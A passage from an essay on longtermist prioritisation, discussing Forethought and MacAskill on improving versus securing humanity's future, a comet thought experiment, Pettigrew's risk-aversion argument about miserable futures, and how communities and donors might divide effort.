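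MacAskill considers the difficulty of the work the strongest objection to his view. His examples of such work include keeping a small group from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as obedience, and settling the rights of digital minds. One country can stockpile masks for a pandemic by itself, but rules about space or digital minds often need many countries to agree. Forethought adds that new fields take years to produce results, so the work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. This delay is a serious objection for someone who expects extinction in five years.

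A low estimate can also be ambiguous. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* notes that a 10 percent chance of a flourishing future could mean that the result depends on what people do, or that someone is 90 percent sure such a future is impossible and otherwise thinks it almost guaranteed. In the second case, effort changes little. Allowing for this possibility makes work on flourishing look about half as promising, which the essay treats as a modest argument for putting survival first. But the same doubt applies to a small chance of survival, which may come mostly from the possibility that the danger was never real.

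### Planning for worlds that beat the odds

Work to improve the quality of the future has to be planned for worlds in which humanity survives. If survival is unlikely, it would probably result from something unexpected, and planners have to guess what that would be.

Suppose a comet is coming and humanity has a 2 percent chance of survival. Half a percentage point is the chance that the comet misses, half a point is the chance that a few thousand people live through the impact in refuges, and one point is the chance that an emergency world government forces every country to build rockets. A donor is considering paying to train the staff of national parliaments.

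| How humanity survives | Share of surviving worlds | Value of the training |
|---|---|---|
| The comet misses | 25% | 8 |
| People live on in refuges | 25% | 0 |
| An emergency government deflects it | 50% | −4 |

If the comet misses, parliaments carry on and training officials helps. If people survive only in refuges, there are no parliaments, so the training doesn't help. Under the emergency government, the rulers use the trained officials to stay in power after the danger has passed. The average value of the training is zero, but a donor who assumed the future would continue like the present would have estimated it at 8.

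The worlds where humanity survives are strange, so experience is a poor guide to what will help there. A historian can say how trained officials affected past governments, but not how they would affect a world dictatorship that has to deflect a comet. Moral views may also need to change, because evidence about why humanity survived can also be evidence about what kind of beings people are and who else deserves concern.

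Surviving worlds also vary, so a plan that helps in one may do harm in another, and a small change in the estimates can change whether the plan looks worthwhile. If the comet missing Earth accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the chance of survival and the emergency government for 0.8, the average value of the training rises from zero to 1.2. Nobody can estimate such shares to within a fifth of a percentage point, so donors who agree on the odds of survival could still argue indefinitely about the shares.

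The event that saves humanity may also destroy the donor's work. Refuges are the clearest example, because if people survive only in refuges, everything outside them is gone. A new constitution, a trained civil service and a campaign's list of supporters all depend on institutions that may not survive the event.

How serious these problems are depends on why survival is unlikely. If survival depends only on luck, such as whether a burst of radiation misses the Earth, the surviving world is otherwise ordinary and the donor can plan for it with ordinary knowledge. The problems are worst when survival requires a war, a coup or a sudden change in how governments behave.

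Lizka and West apply a similar rule to animals. They would count benefits after an AI transition only given a concrete reason to expect them to last. A law, for example, might persist after its purpose has gone. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and AI systems that enforced such a policy could keep factory farms running even if nobody ate the meat. Preventing a law of that kind might help animals in many futures, though they knew of no specific opportunity to do so.

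In the comet example, a store of seeds and printed manuals would be extremely valuable in the refuges and slightly useful elsewhere, so its average value is clearly positive. But it would help only in the 2 percent of cases where humanity survives. A donor should compare it with work that raises that 2 percent chance, and with the clinic that relieves pain in every case.

### Whether the future is worth saving

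So far, the value of survival, V, has been assumed to be positive, and the dispute has been about its size. Some doubts could lower the estimate of V or even make it negative.

If humanity died out, another species might take its place. If a pandemic killed every human but left other animals alive, another intelligent species might evolve in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that such a species would build a civilisation. It also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If there is a 50 percent chance that an equally good civilisation replaces humanity, the expected loss to the distant future is half as large, but the loss to the 8.2 billion people now alive stays the same.

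A long future could also be bad. In a footnote to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering should weigh 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. Suppose five-sixths of surviving futures are happy, and each of the rest contains as much suffering as a happy one contains happiness. The future is then worth having if suffering weighs 4 times as much as happiness, but not if it weighs 10 times as much. MacAskill expects terrible futures to be rarer than missed opportunities for good ones, and suspects that improving good futures usually deserves priority over preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

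Pettigrew builds a more surprising argument from aversion to risk. He relies on a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a rational person can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In its simplest use, the value of an act is

N + R(p)V,

where R turns the probability of survival into a weight. Someone with R(p) = p has no aversion to risk. Someone with R(p) = p^1.5 is moderately averse. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who finds about 35 new species for certain as good as a coin toss between 100 and none.

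In this formula, an extra percentage point of survival is worth 1.5√p points of ordinary expected value, which is 1.48 when p is 98 percent but only 0.21 when p is 2 percent. A risk-averse person therefore values removing a small danger more than someone who maximizes expected value would, but values improving a slim chance of survival much less. Pettigrew reports that Buchak made a similar division in a lecture. She argued that a fixed sum is better spent on averting extinction than on improving present health, but better spent on present health than on raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. When extinction is almost certain, survival is a long shot like that wonderful future.

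Pettigrew then adds a future worse than extinction. He imagines four possibilities:

| Future | Probability | Value, in years of very happy life |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | Nearly all the rest | 10¹³ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁶ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in a billion | −10¹⁹ |

A charity that works for a long happy future might also make a long miserable one more likely, because it may lengthen the future without making it happy. Pettigrew assumes that the charity adds probability to the happy, mediocre and miserable futures in the ratio 3:2:1. An expected-value maximiser should support it. But with a risk function of p^1.5, a unit of probability on the miserable future counts about a thousand times as much as a unit on the happy one. The charity then does more harm than good, and a risk-averse person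 should prefer a quiet end to humanity.

Pettigrew extends this to people who don't mind risk themselves. Suppose a climber leads seven others on one rope and can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. If three of the eight would rather turn back, he thinks she should turn back, because a choice that may seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious. Since most people are averse to risk, he suggests that choices about humanity's future may also call for caution.

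Pettigrew doesn't claim to have proved this, and he expects many readers to think the conclusion shows a mistake somewhere. He considers several replies. Art and science might make a happy future better, while nothing comparable makes a miserable one worse. The existence of intelligent beings might be good in itself, though he doubts that this adds anything when their lives are miserable. Future people might have evolved to be less cautious, but those who end up in the miserable future would still have had reason to want caution. Counting animals and artificial minds doesn't settle the matter either, because a long future could contain far more of them living in misery, as animals in factory farms do now.

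Another reply uses Pettigrew's own numbers. If a charity makes extinction less likely and leaves the proportions among the surviving futures unchanged, then for every billion units of probability it moves away from extinction, almost all go to the mediocre future, about 1,000 to the happy one and one to the miserable one. The miserable future is a million times as bad as the mediocre one is good, so even ignoring the happy future, the gain is about 1,000 times the loss. Risk aversion hardly changes this. Pettigrew's conclusion depends on his assumption that the charity raises the probability of the miserable future by far more than its proportional share. That may be true of some projects, such as research that creates dangerous viruses to study them, but it is hardly true of a mission to deflect an asteroid.

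The argument is harder to dismiss when survival is unlikely. In the earlier example, five-sixths of surviving futures are happy and one-sixth are as miserable as the others are happy. For an altruist with the same aversion to risk, raising the chance of survival is worthwhile if it starts at 98 percent but not if it starts at 2 percent. Starting from 2 percent, it would be worthwhile only if at least 88 percent of surviving futures were happy. An expected-value maximiser would want to raise the chance from either starting point.

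People now alive still have interests that matter, and most of them want to go on living. Anyone who fears a miserable future also has a third option, which is to make such futures less likely. For example, a donor could prefer projects that lower the risks of both dictatorship and extinction.

### Dividing the work

A community should usually divide its money and effort among several approaches, because the first people to work on a problem tend to achieve more than those who join later.

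Suppose 100 people could each work on preventing extinction or in a health clinic. The first 20 people on prevention would each do as much good as ten clinic workers, the next 20 would each do as much as two, and everyone after that would do half as much as one. The best plan puts 40 people on prevention and 60 in clinics. Someone choosing between the two should therefore work on prevention if fewer than 40 people already do, and otherwise join a clinic, even if they think extinction is the most important problem in the world.

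People with different skills can also do more for both near-term good and survival by specializing than by each dividing their time. Imagine a nurse who can produce 10 units of near-term good in a year or 1 unit of progress on survival, and an engineer who can produce 4 of either. If both split their time equally, together they produce 7 units of near-term good and 2.5 of progress. If the nurse works only on near-term good and the engineer only on survival, they produce 10 and 4.

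Lizka and West doubt that established animal charities should start hiring for speculative AI projects, but wouldn't be surprised if particular people with a good opportunity should take it. A movement can also combine rival responses to transformative AI better than one person can in a single career. Some advocates can seek results within five years, while others build skills and contacts that would be useful if the world stays recognisable for thirty.

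Donors can move money faster than people can change jobs, so they are well placed to correct imbalances between prevention and other work. If a frightening report sends everyone rushing into prevention, a donor might pay to keep a clinic open. If prevention is losing staff to despair, a donor might fund salaries there. Donors need to tell each other what they are funding, or several may fill the same gap and leave others open.

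People who disagree about the odds can also divide the work. A group whose members put survival at 2, 20 and 80 percent doesn't need to agree on one figure before acting. The member who says 80 percent can work on improving the quality of the future, since that work is more valuable when survival is more likely. The one who says 2 percent can relieve pain or look for a way to raise the odds, depending on how much they think effort can change them. They should still argue about the numbers, because if one of them is badly wrong, too many of the group's members are working on the wrong problem.
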